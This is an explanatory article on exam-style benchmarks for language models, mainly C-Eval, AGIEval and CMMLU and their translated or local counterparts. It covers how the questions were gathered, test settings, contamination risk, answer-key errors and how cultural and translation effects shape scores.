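# Exam-style benchmarks for language models: C-Eval, AGIEval, CMMLU and the limits of exam scores

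## What an exam-style benchmark is and why Chinese models got their own

An exam-style benchmark tests a language model with questions taken from, or modeled on, exams for people. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict text piece by piece. Researchers give the model a fixed set of school, university and licensing exam questions and report the percentage it answers correctly. C-Eval, AGIEval and CMMLU, which came out between April and June 2023, became the standard exam-style benchmarks for Chinese, and developers still run them.

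### One item and the vocabulary around it

Huang, Bai and colleagues, in *C-EVAL*, the 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark, print a sample question from college economics. It begins "the more the Lorenz curve is convex to the horizontal axis" and offers four endings, each of which pairs a claim about the Gini coefficient with a claim about incomes:

| Option | Gini coefficient | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
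| A | larger | more unequal |
| B | larger | more equal |
| C | smaller | more unequal |
| D | smaller | more equal |

The Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest tenth of a population, the poorest fifth, and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal. The further it sags towards the horizontal axis, the more unequal the incomes, and the Gini coefficient measures this sag. So the answer is A.

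An item is a question together with its answer options. The wrong options are called distractors, and the answer key lists the answers counted as correct. An item's difficulty depends heavily on its distractors, some of which are easier to rule out than others. Options B and C contradict the meaning of the Gini coefficient, which rises with inequality, so anyone who knows that can narrow the choice to A or D without having heard of the Lorenz curve.

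C-Eval has 13,948 items in 52 subjects, from middle-school biology to the exam for tax accountants, divided into three splits. The development split holds five items per subject, which serve as worked examples. Developers can tune their settings on the 1,346 items of the validation split. The reported score comes from the 12,342 items of the test split, whose answers Huang and colleagues keep private. It is based on accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. The headline figure is the plain average of the 52 subject accuracies, so a small subject counts as much as a large one. Each item has four options, so the baseline is the roughly 25 percent that blind guessing would score.

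The same model can get quite different C-Eval scores depending on how the tester puts the question, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the test setting. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains no solved examples. In few-shot testing, it contains a few, usually the five from the development split. The tester can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Huang and colleagues report that the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, changed little across these settings. It scored 66.4 percent zero-shot, 68.7 with five examples, and 68.3 with five examples and a chain of thought. GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University, fell from 44.0 to 40.3 to 28.8 across the same settings.

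Two more terms recur throughout. A base model has learned only to predict text; developers then train it further to follow instructions, and what comes out is the chat model that the public uses. The difference matters for testing, because Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CMMLU*, found that solved examples help base models and do nothing for models with the further training. A static benchmark is one whose questions stay the same from one model to the next, as they do in all three of these. (A dynamic benchmark draws or writes new questions for each round of testing.)

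### From single tasks to school subjects

Researchers tested language software long before they gave it exams, but only one skill at a time. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) mentions two typical examples: SQuAD, which measures whether a system can find an answer in a passage, and SNLI, which measures whether it can tell that one sentence follows from another. Most systems were also built for a single task. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) was a response to the way such systems struggled as soon as the data changed, and it combined nine existing English tasks under one average score. The tasks included judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was favourable and whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. GLUE also kept the answers to four of its test sets private, as C-Eval would do five years later.

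The best models passed the human score on GLUE within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time.

Chinese had nothing comparable until Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) assembled nine tasks in *CLUE*. They insisted on text originally written in Chinese and wanted some tasks specific to the language. In one, the system reads a passage with a gap and picks the missing idiom from ten candidates. Another uses reading-comprehension questions from exams for language learners, so CLUE already included a few exam items. The best model averaged 74.9, against 85.1 for people. Each task came with its own training examples, as many as 577,000 for the idioms, so a CLUE score mostly showed how well a model could learn a task from examples.

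*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark that did away with a training set and provided only five worked examples per subject and a small validation split. Models had by then been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and MMLU was meant to test how much they had learned and could apply. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for American graduate admission and medical licensing exams.

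The format caught on because it distinguished large models from small ones and left room for improvement. Three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 25 percent, no better than guessing, while the largest reached 43.9 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90 percent, more than forty points higher, though for some subjects the estimate was an educated guess. C-Eval and CMMLU adopted almost all of the test's design, including the four options and the five examples per subject.

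### Why multiple choice

Exam-style benchmarks rely on multiple-choice questions mostly because they are easy to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues considered having models write free text but decided against it because there was no standard way to grade it. With four lettered options, a program can compare the model's letter with the answer key at almost no cost, and two testers who start from the same letters get the same count. Zhong and colleagues followed the same logic with real exam papers, removing every question that would have needed an expert marker and keeping the multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank ones.

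This has a price, and C-Eval paid it in an odd place. It includes the standard middle-school subjects except for English and Chinese, and Chinese is missing because that exam consists largely of written answers. A test of ability in Chinese thus leaves out the school subject called Chinese at that level. (The high-school version is in.)

Huang and colleagues also gave a more ambitious reason for using multiple-choice questions, calling them "a simple but good proxy" for the potential of a model's advanced abilities. They thought that if a base model has the knowledge and reasoning to pick the right option, developers can bring these out in real applications with some specialised training. That may well be true, but it is a conjecture about training that exam scores alone cannot test. Ease of marking would justify the format even if the conjecture were false, but it is not a reason to read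 the score as a measure of advanced ability.

### Why a translation would not do

By early 2023 MMLU was the usual benchmark, and OpenAI had machine-translated it to test GPT-4 in other languages. Chinese developers were releasing their first chat models in quick succession: Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Fudan University's MOSS and Tsinghua's ChatGLM. The best available benchmark for them was still CLUE, which dated from the previous generation of models. In April, Zeng (2023) noted in *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* that there was no Chinese counterpart to MMLU for these models, and offered 11,900 questions in medicine, law, psychology and education as a start.

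Translating MMLU would have been quick, but Huang and colleagues argued that even a flawless translation would miss what Chinese users mainly care about, such as Chinese law, history and culture. One MMLU law question, for example, is whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a no-trespassing sign and is injured by an explosive charge that the householder has buried in the driveway. In Chinese, the question would still test the common law of the English-speaking world, and a correct answer would be little evidence that a model can help a tenant in Chengdu with a lease. Li and colleagues added that some material, most obviously ancient Chinese, cannot be translated at all. They marked 16 of CMMLU's 67 subjects as specific to China, including driving rules and food culture, where the right answer may be wrong elsewhere.

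The local questions made some difference to the results. In zero-shot tests on C-Eval, GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and engineering but by only 1.1 in the humanities. On CMMLU, the small Chinese model Baichuan2-13B finished nine points behind GPT-4 overall but beat it in eight subjects, six of them specific to China. Knowledge of China seems to be partly separate from other knowledge, and a translated test would have missed it. But GPT-4, which nobody had tailored to Chinese, still came first on both benchmarks. The case for a home-grown exam is strong for law and literature but rather weak for subjects like physics and mathematics, which make up a good part of both benchmarks and could have been tested with a careful translation.

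The three benchmarks addressed this gap, with somewhat different aims. Microsoft's AGIEval, which is bilingual, appeared in April 2023. Zhong and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models with human candidates, so they used official exams such as the Gaokao (China's college entrance exam) and the American SAT. C-Eval followed in May and CMMLU in June. Both are entirely in Chinese and cover a broad range of subjects, as MMLU does. The usual pass mark in Chinese exams is 60 percent, and almost no models reached it at first. GPT-4 was the only model above it in C-Eval's first results.

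Those first results left out the best-known commercial Chinese chatbots, Wenxin Yiyan, Tongyi Qianwen and iFLYTEK's Xinghuo, because Huang and colleagues had no authorisation to test them and publish their scores. The chatbots' makers could submit answers to the C-Eval website, see the score, and then decide whether to show it on the public leaderboard. Because companies can withhold poor scores, the leaderboard tends to over-represent models that did well.

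### Who uses the scores now

Developers of base models use exam-style benchmarks the most. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so its developers need benchmarks "that do not require instruction following" (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026). Multiple-choice questions fit well because the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the tester checks which of the four letters the model rates as the most likely continuation.

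In *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan used C-Eval, CMMLU and 11 other benchmarks to test whether a new internal layout improves a model. They trained two models of 69 billion parameters on the same 5 trillion tokens (word pieces), one with the new layout and one with the usual one. The model with the new layout scored 79.5 on C-Eval and 80.2 on CMMLU, compared with 76.1 and 77.4 for the other. It gained about four points on both exams between a test at about 1.4 trillion tokens and the end of training. Because the two models learned from the same data, any exam questions that had leaked into it should have helped both to a similar degree, so the difference between their scores is easier to trust than the scores themselves.

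Researchers also use the scores to find out what abilities a model has lost. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), researchers disabled parts of several models and tested whether they could still handle Chinese. When they targeted Chinese ability, three of the models dropped to between 24 and 30 percent on C-Eval and CMMLU, close to what guessing would score.

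Technical reports from 2026 still use the tests of 2023. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists C-Eval and CMMLU, each with five examples, as tests of Chinese understanding, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists both, along with AGIEval, as tests of world knowledge. The DeepSeek-V4 base models now score above 90 on C-Eval. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) kept AGIEval and C-Eval but no longer listed CMMLU. DeepSeek also measured how well its base models predict the company's own documents, code and academic material. Outside China, *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses AGIEval to evaluate a small English-language base model.

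For finished chat models, the results table in *OpenCompass* (2026), the paper on a widely used Chinese testing platform, uses six other benchmarks instead of C-Eval and CMMLU. The six still include an exam, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition.

Buyers, journalists and officials usually see these scores in a release announcement or on a leaderboard, when they want to know which product handles Chinese better or how far the domestic industry has come. The test setting is easy to miss there, and scores reported under the name CMMLU can come from different procedures. In EvalScope's *C-MMLU*, a documentation page for ready-made testing software, the default is to give the model no solved examples and have it reason step by step before answering (zero-shot with a chain of thought), whereas the developers of Step 3.5 Flash gave their model five solved examples.

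## How the questions of C-Eval, AGIEval and CMMLU were collected

Exam questions are easy to find in Chinese. Schools, universities and licensing bodies set them all the time, and past papers, practice papers and answer booklets are all over the internet. Choosing among them is harder. An official exam is carefully made, and there are figures on how real candidates did. But everyone who prepares for it practises on the old papers, so websites have copied the questions many times, and a model may well have read them in training, answers included. A practice paper from a single high school is more obscure, so a model is less likely to have seen it, but nobody knows what an average candidate would score on it. AGIEval used official exams, while C-Eval avoided them and CMMLU mostly did too.

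### C-Eval: practice papers in PDF files

Huang and colleagues started from a list of subjects. For middle and high school they took the standard curriculum, without English. For college they went through the Ministry of Education's 13 categories of undergraduate majors and picked 25 subjects, at least one from each category. The 12 professional subjects come from the government's directory of vocational qualifications and include the exams for physicians, lawyers, civil servants and fire engineers. School subjects ended up as a fairly small part of the benchmark:

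| Level | Subjects | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 |
| College | 25 | 6,249 |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 |

Most of C-Eval's questions come from mock exams that anyone can download, or from small local exams such as those that individual high schools put online. For the college level, the team also used past papers shared by students at top universities. The remaining 2,000 or so are mock questions for the national graduate entrance exam, used with permission from Weipu, a website that does not make them freely available. They make up about a seventh of the benchmark and nearly a third of its college questions, though Huang and colleagues call them a minor fraction of the college questions.

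They also preferred PDF and Word files to web pages, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that models have trained on the questions. Developers gather much of their training text by copying web pages in bulk, including any questions and answers that appear there in plain text. Questions in a PDF are less likely to be extracted in a usable form.

Using such files took a lot of manual work. The team converted the PDFs to text and then separated each question from its options and answer, by program where the layout allowed it and otherwise by hand. Language models of this kind read only text, and text extraction can easily turn 10² into 102, which leaves the question with no correct answer. So the team retyped the formulas in LaTeX, a notation that writes mathematics in ordinary characters, and made sure that every formula compiled without an error. This check catches a missing bracket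 but not a wrong exponent. Nine authors collected the questions and checked one another's work, and the questions then went through several more rounds of human checking.

Every item also had to have exactly four options, as most already did. The team threw out questions with fewer and randomly deleted wrong options from questions with more. This made the guessing baseline the same for every item, but it probably made some items easier. If a question has four distractors and one of them is the mistake that most candidates make, random deletion removes that one a quarter of the time. An exam board could instead delete the distractor that the fewest people choose, but for mock exams from the internet there is no record of what people chose.

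C-Eval aimed for about 200 questions per subject, but the totals range from 125 in middle-school geography to 557 in college economics. Because the headline score is an average over subjects, one geography question affects it more than four times as much as one economics question. Within each subject, five questions were set aside as worked examples and the rest were split at random between validation and test in a ratio of one to nine. The validation split averages fewer than 30 questions per subject, too few to judge a model on a single subject. Its overall average is still a good estimate of the test average. GPT-4, for example, scored 66.7 percent on validation and 66.4 percent on test.

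The development items come with written-out solutions, for testers who want the model to reason before it answers. One of them, from high-school chemistry, asks in what ratio to mix a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 to get a pH of 11. The solution starts from the concentrations. A litre of the alkali contains 0.1 moles of hydroxide ions, a litre of the acid contains 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions to neutralise them, and a litre of the mixture should have 0.001 moles of hydroxide left over. With x litres of acid and y litres of alkali,

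(0.1y − 0.01x) / (x + y) = 0.001,

so x : y is 9 : 1. A candidate who gets the ratio the wrong way round will find 1 : 9 among the options.

GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of these solutions. The team gave it five human-written solutions as examples, along with the correct answer to each new question, and then revised the drafts. This took less work than writing all 260 explanations by hand. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so helping to write the worked examples might have given it a small advantage, although its score was about the same with them as without.

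### AGIEval: official exams, mostly secondhand

Zhong and colleagues chose exams that many people take. About 12 million candidates sit the Gaokao each year, 2 million the Chinese civil service exam, 1.7 million the SAT, 820,000 the Chinese lawyer qualification test and 170,000 the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They argued that such exams set an officially recognised standard for people, so a model's result on them should be more meaningful than its result on a dataset that researchers created to test models.

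They collected the Gaokao and SAT questions themselves, from public websites. Everything else came from datasets that other researchers had already published:

| Exam | Items | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | 2,080 | Collected for AGIEval |
| SAT | 426 | Collected for AGIEval |
| Chinese lawyer qualification | 2,000 | JEC-QA |
| Chinese civil service | 1,302 | LogiQA |
| LSAT | 1,000 | Two earlier collections of exams from 1991 to 2016 |
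| American mathematics competitions | 1,000 | MATH |
| GRE and GMAT (graduate and business school admission) | 254 | AQuA-RAT |

By this count, 5,556 of the 8,062 items, or 69 percent, were reused. Reuse saved a great deal of labour, but it means that AGIEval covers some of these exams only in part. Its GRE and GMAT items are all algebraic word problems, whereas the real GMAT also has sections on verbal reasoning and analytical writing. The civil service items are all logic questions. Half of them are English translations from the Chinese, so a model's score on that half is not a score on any exam that people sit in English.

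The test set of JEC-QA was not publicly available, so Zhong and colleagues took AGIEval's lawyer qualification questions from its training set, which its makers had published for training models. Any benchmark that reuses a published dataset risks testing models on questions they have already seen, and the risk is especially high when those questions were published for training.

Official exams provide human scores to compare with those of models. For the lawyer, civil service and competition questions, AGIEval takes the human results from the earlier papers. For the other exams, it uses the average candidate's mark and the mark that puts a candidate in the top 1 percent, both rescaled to a maximum of 100. These are 66 and 94 on the SAT, and 56 and 91 on the LSAT.

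AGIEval's human scores are less precise than they look. All three parts of the LSAT have the same pair of human scores, and so do both parts of the SAT, because the team only had marks for each exam as a whole. AGIEval therefore doesn't show whether people find the logic part of the LSAT harder than the reading part. Human and model scores also don't cover the same work in exams with written answers. The human average of 65 in Gaokao Chinese, for example, presumably includes marks for the essay, which the model never writes.

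### CMMLU: quiz shows and food culture

For CMMLU, Li and colleagues hired four people with at least an undergraduate education, who spent about 250 hours collecting questions by hand. Like the C-Eval team, they worried that models might already have seen the material, so they looked for mock exams, quiz-show questions and documents that were not openly available. More than 80 percent of the questions came from PDF files processed with text recognition software. CMMLU has 11,528 questions, with at least 105 in each of its 67 subjects. Apart from the worked examples, all of them are test questions, and there is no separate validation split.

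CMMLU's collectors were less strict about formulas than the C-Eval team. About half of the mathematical and chemical expressions in CMMLU are in LaTeX. The rest are in plain text, which the collectors could use if an expression was common and unambiguous.

CMMLU differs from C-Eval mainly in its subjects. C-Eval's subjects follow school curricula, degree programmes and licences. CMMLU includes many of the same subjects but adds some that few people take exams in, such as food culture. In some of its 16 China-specific subjects, the right answer depends on Chinese law. For example, a driver with 50 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood is over the limit in China but under it in England, so a model trained mostly on English text could learn a lot about drink-driving and still choose the wrong answer. These questions need more upkeep than physics questions because a change in the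 law can make the answer key wrong.

Li and colleagues also estimated how many of their items were faulty, which most benchmark builders did not do at the time. They drew 5 percent of the questions in each subject at random, looked up the answers online, and concluded that in around 2 percent of items the answer key was wrong or the correct answer was missing from the options. That would be about 230 items in the whole benchmark. They thought this did little harm because most models were struggling to reach 60 percent, and that seems right for the models of 2023. The errors matter more for a model that scores above 90, because two points are a large share of what it has left to gain.

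Side by side, the three benchmarks look like this:

| | C-Eval | AGIEval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 13,948 | 8,062 | 11,528 |
| Divisions | 52 subjects | 20 tasks | 67 subjects |
| Language | Chinese | Chinese and English | Chinese |
| Main sources | Mock and local exams; about 2,000 licensed items | Official exams, over two-thirds of the items from older datasets | Mock exams, quiz shows, less accessible documents |
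| Answer format | Four options | Options or a short fill-in answer | Four options |
| Human scores | None | Average and top candidates | None |
| Test answers | Private | Public | Public |

C-Eval and CMMLU lack human scores, so it is hard to judge what a given percentage means. Readers of both papers tend to use the Chinese pass mark of 60 percent instead. But that mark is meant for complete exams, which have written questions and an examiner who sets the difficulty, and there is no particular reason it should apply to multiple-choice questions drawn from hundreds of different exams. A benchmark builder who wants both obscure questions and human norms would have to pay people to take the test.

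### What went missing with the written questions

All three teams dropped the questions that need a human marker. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, kept them, and their results give some idea of what the other benchmarks miss. Their benchmark, GAOKAO-Bench, contains 1,781 objective questions, which a program can mark, and 1,030 subjective ones, all from the national Gaokao papers of 2010 to 2022. Most of the subjective questions are open-ended, and the others ask the candidate to fill a gap or correct a text. Two teachers marked each subjective answer, and their marks were averaged.

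The models did worse on these questions, as one would expect when there are no options to choose from. In the mathematics paper for science students, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 earned 54.5 percent of the marks on objective questions and 24.6 percent on subjective ones. More surprising is what happened to the comparison with ERNIE-Bot, the English name of Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan:

| Percentage of marks earned | GPT-4 | ERNIE-Bot |
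|---|---|---|
| All subjects, objective | 71.6 | 56.6 |
| All subjects, subjective | 50.8 | 48.4 |
| Chinese, objective | 52.1 | 46.7 |
| Chinese, subjective | 50.3 | 57.1 |

GPT-4 leads by 15 points on the objective questions but by only about two on the subjective ones, and on the subjective questions in Chinese it trails by nearly seven. Someone who used only the multiple-choice results to choose the better writer of Chinese would have picked the wrong model. One pair of models on one exam is too little evidence that multiple-choice tests generally favour foreign models, but it does show that leaving out the written part can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

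The same study also makes clear why it was left out. Two teachers mark each answer, so testing five models on 1,030 questions takes 10,300 separate judgements, and each new model adds another 2,060.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to replace the teachers with a model. They had teachers write marking criteria for every question, with points for each step of an answer, and gave these to GPT-4 Turbo together with the models' answers. In the sciences, its totals came within about 2 percent of the teachers'. In the humanities, it gave all five models higher totals than the teachers did, by 22 to 50 points out of 750. Its ranking of the answers agreed fairly well with the teachers' (correlations of 0.83 to 0.86), and slightly less well without the marking criteria. So by late 2023 the cost of marking was no longer a decisive argument against written questions in the sciences, though it was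 a better argument in the humanities, where written answers matter most.

GAOKAO-Bench uses official exam papers, and its questions are as exposed to copying as AGIEval's. The Gaokao takes place every June, so Zhang and colleagues planned to add the new questions each year. Their first supplement contained the objective questions from 2023. GPT-4 scored 71.0 percent on these, close to its result on the older papers, while the small model ChatGLM-6B fell from 30.8 to 24.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues attributed the differences to normal variation in the exam's difficulty.

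### Three more collections from the same months

Several other teams were gathering Chinese exam questions in the spring of 2023. Zeng's collection, MMCU, took its law questions from the national legal qualification exam, its education questions from the Gaokao and its medical questions from university exams. Unlike C-Eval and CMMLU, it kept questions with more than one correct answer, which real Chinese exams often include. These questions make scores harder to interpret. The best model scored 23.9 percent in law, and Zeng describes the law results as close to random. But if any combination of four options may be correct, there are 15 possible answers, and a random guess matches the key exactly less than 7 percent of the time. The law results may therefore reflect slightly more legal knowledge than Zeng's comparison suggests.

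For *M3KE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023) collected 20,477 four-option questions in 71 tasks from public websites. They used entrance exam questions wherever they could because they considered these better, whereas the C-Eval team tried to avoid them. M3KE's questions start at primary school level, and their subjects include religion, film, dance and the plots of classical novels. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 48 percent, and the best open Chinese model scored 33 percent.

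*Xiezhi* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is by far the largest collection, with 249,587 questions. About 170,000 come from exams, from primary school to adult education, and a program generated the other 80,000. The program finds Chinese academic papers with "survey" or "review" in the title, picks out the longest sentences, and blanks out a key term for the model to supply. It can keep producing questions as new papers appear, but no examiner has looked at most of the generated questions. The team also largely automated the cleaning, for example by searching for phrases like "as shown in the figure below" to remove questions that depend on a missing picture. Xiezhi's advertised total of 516 disciplines adds together three levels of the official classification, with 13 broad categories, 118 fields and 385 subfields.

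Xiezhi also has 50 options per question instead of four, which cuts the guessing baseline to 2 percent. Three of the distractors are meant to be confusing, and the other 46 are drawn at random from other questions. In a question about which instrument measures air pressure, the options include the barometer, the thermometer, the rain gauge, computer science and pork. A person would rule out most of the list at a glance, but Gu and colleagues report that the accuracy of all the 2023 models they tested dropped sharply as the number of options grew.

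Xiezhi, C-Eval and M3KE reportedly drew on the same openly available exam material. If so, these Chinese benchmarks overlap, and high scores on two or three of them are weaker evidence of a model's ability than high scores on independent benchmarks would be.

### The first scores

GPT-4 averaged 66.4 percent on C-Eval, ahead of ChatGPT at 51.0 and Anthropic's Claude at 50.5. The best model from a Chinese developer, GLM-130B, averaged 44.0. Scores varied widely by subject. GPT-4 got 88.0 percent in middle-school biology and 38.8 in high-school Chinese, its worst subject.

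Huang and colleagues also reported separate scores for C-Eval Hard, which consists of eight of the 52 subjects: high-school mathematics, physics and chemistry, college physics and chemistry, advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, and probability and statistics. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 53.3 percent, Claude 37.6 and ChatGPT 36.7. The other eight models scored between 24.4 and 32.1, a range in which it is difficult to tell knowledge from lucky guesses. C-Eval Hard was therefore too difficult to be of much use for ranking most of the models, though it separated the top three from the rest quite clearly.

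The name C-Eval Hard is a little misleading, because the team chose its eight subjects for their complicated formulas and multi-step reasoning, not for how poorly models scored on them. The set includes high-school physics, where GPT-4 scored 65.1 percent, but leaves out high-school Chinese and the exam for fire engineers, where GPT-4 scored 45.0 percent on the latter. A low score on C-Eval Hard in 2023 indicated trouble with mathematics and the exact sciences in particular.

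AGIEval reported the more striking result, that GPT-4 scored 95 percent on SAT Math when it could write out its reasoning before answering. AGIEval estimates that the top 1 percent of candidates score 94. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it scored 64.6, slightly below the average candidate's 66. The two scores are for the same 220 questions but give very different impressions of how good GPT-4 was at school mathematics.

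The rest of the results were mixed. With written-out reasoning, GPT-4 scored 92.5 percent in Gaokao English and 80.6 on the logic part of the LSAT, both well above the average candidate. In Gaokao physics it scored 45.5, against a human average of 71. It scored around 30 percent on both halves of the Chinese lawyer qualification test, against human averages of 71 and 58. Over all tasks it averaged 58.4, compared with 67 for average candidates and 91 for the best.

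Zhong and colleagues also examined why models failed. They asked doctoral students and researchers to review the written reasoning behind 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers from each task. In most cases ChatGPT had understood the question, and its logic was the weakest point. One LSAT puzzle has the rule that if Myers is on the team, neither Ortega nor Paine can be. ChatGPT rejected a team because Ortega and Paine were both on it, even though Myers was not. On a multiple-choice test, this error gets the same score as a failure to understand the rule.

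Most models scored below 60 percent on CMMLU, and GPT-4 scored highest with about 71. These scores are from the January 2024 revision of a paper first published in June 2023. The revision includes newer models that Li and colleagues had added, such as Baichuan2-13B, which was released in September 2023, three months after the questions and answers went online.

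## Translated questions or local exams for other languages

An exam-style benchmark in another language can be translated from an existing one or built from exams given where people speak the language. With a translation, a model answers the same questions in Thai as in English, so its two scores should be comparable. But translation introduces mistakes, and questions about subjects such as American law remain in the benchmark. Local exams cover what local users need to know, such as the Thai highway code. However, the Thai and English scores then come from different questions, so a lower score in Thai may only mean that the Thai exam was harder.

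### Translating the same questions

Most translated benchmarks start from MMLU, the English benchmark that C-Eval and CMMLU imitated. ChatGPT translated one popular version into 26 languages. For MMMLU, released in 2024, OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU's test questions into 14 languages, about 197,000 items in all.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) contains 589,764 items in 42 languages. The team translated the English questions into 41 languages with Google Translate. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers corrected some of the questions in 11 more languages. The team used OpenAI's human translations for another ten languages and kept the machine translations for the remaining 16. The quality is therefore uneven. For example, the items in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, come from OpenAI's professional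 translators, while those in Igbo, another major Nigerian language, come from Google Translate. If a model scores differently in the two, the translation could be the reason.

A poor translation can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions in three languages. Models generally did better on the human version in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better on the machine version in Yoruba. This is probably because much of the Yoruba in their training data was machine-translated. A test in machine-translated Yoruba overstates how well a model understands Yoruba speakers.

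Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, put every language through the same procedure instead. They began with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. After they had merged duplicates and corrected the English, 11,829 questions were left, and the benchmark has all of them in each of 29 languages. The translation went in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, leaving formulas, program code and currency symbols as they were.
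2. The same model compared its translation with the English and listed the problems.
3. It revised the translation accordingly.
4. A model from OpenAI looked for serious discrepancies, which went to people for review.

In each of 15 languages, two professional translators who were native speakers then rated a sample of 280 items for accuracy, fluency and completeness on a scale of 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 4.70 in Chinese and 4.06 in Yoruba. The team retranslated only the Yoruba law questions, because their scores were too low. The other languages got no such check. The whole project, including the test runs, cost nearly $80,000.

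Because the questions are the same, MMLU-ProX gives a fairly direct picture of the gaps between languages in the first half of 2025. These are the scores of three of the strongest models in the study, in percent:

| Language | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-235B (reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Spanish | 80.2 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| Chinese | 78.0 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Hindi | 77.5 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
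| Swahili | 75.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Yoruba | 57.0 | 53.4 | 49.3 |
| Wolof | 58.6 | 43.2 | 36.9 |

Scores in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi differed by at most about five points. Swahili scores were up to ten points below English. In Yoruba and Wolof, all three models scored more than 20 points lower than in English. Translation errors may explain some of that drop, since translation accuracy ratings were also lowest in these two languages, but the ratings still averaged above 4, so translation probably doesn't explain most of it.

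Even identical questions don't guarantee comparable scores. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 28.9 percent in Serbian and 0.0 in Czech. With ten options, blind guessing would score about 10 percent, so a zero almost certainly means the marking program could not find an answer in the model's output. GPT-4o scored 59.9 percent in English, 69.6 in German and 45.8 in Japanese, and it seems unlikely that its German was really ten points better than its English. A tester who sees a pattern like this should read some of the model's raw answers, with help from someone who knows the language, before drawing conclusions about language ability.

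### American questions in 42 languages

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would contain questions about American government. To find out how many MMLU questions depend on cultural knowledge, Singh and colleagues drew 50 from each of its 57 subjects and had at least three people review each one. They classed a question as culturally sensitive if most of its reviewers thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

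By this standard, 792 of the 2,850 questions, or 28 percent, were culturally sensitive. Most of them concerned the United States or Europe. Of the questions that needed knowledge of a region, 64.5 percent were about North America and 20.4 percent about Europe. The share was 68 percent in the humanities and only around 3 percent in science, mathematics and engineering. In one subject, Moral Scenarios, every sampled question counted as sensitive, since the instructions ask the model to judge by "moral standards in the US". (The 28 percent describes the average subject. In the full benchmark, the larger subjects weigh more, so the figure there may be different.)

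Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on all 2,850 questions, and again on the sensitive and neutral questions separately. Compared with the ranking on the full set, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by 3.7 places in total, and 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive ones, by 7.3 places in total. Models that changed rank typically moved a little over one place.

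Part of this difference comes from the sizes of the two question sets. The neutral questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the full ranking. A ranking based on the 792 sensitive questions also varies more by chance than one based on the 2,058 neutral ones. In a smaller version of the benchmark, with 200 questions of each kind per language, the rankings still moved more on the sensitive questions, especially in languages with little text online. But 200 questions are not many for telling similar models apart.

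The direction of the rank changes is more informative than their number. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell three places on the sensitive questions in each of French, German and Spanish, as one would expect if it were weaker than its rivals on facts about America and Europe. The models that tended to rise were Aya Expanse and Command R, both from Cohere, whose research lab led the study. The sensitive questions are mostly about the United States, so they are a poor guide for a buyer in Madrid who wants the model that is more accurate about Spain.

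The models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones. The large open models, for example, averaged 66.8 percent on the sensitive questions and 61.6 percent on the neutral ones. This is because more than 80 percent of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while 45 percent of the neutral ones come from science, mathematics and engineering. In the smaller version, models did better on the neutral questions. Having equal numbers of sensitive and neutral questions would not by itself reverse the averages, so the choice of questions must have changed as well. Singh and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the two scores separately, but the gap between them means little unless both sets of questions cover a similar mix of subjects.

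### Collecting local exams

Several teams have followed C-Eval and CMMLU by gathering exams in a single language. ArabicMMLU (2024) covers 40 tasks from primary school to professional level, including driving tests and bar exams. M3Exam (2023) has school exams in nine languages at three levels, and some questions include pictures.

The largest collection is *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), with 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. The team looked for school and university exams, professional exams in fields such as law and medicine, and exams for regional licences, such as those for driving a car or handling a boat. Programs extracted the questions from PDFs and web forms. Native speakers then compared them with the originals, corrected mistakes and removed questions that needed a picture or table.

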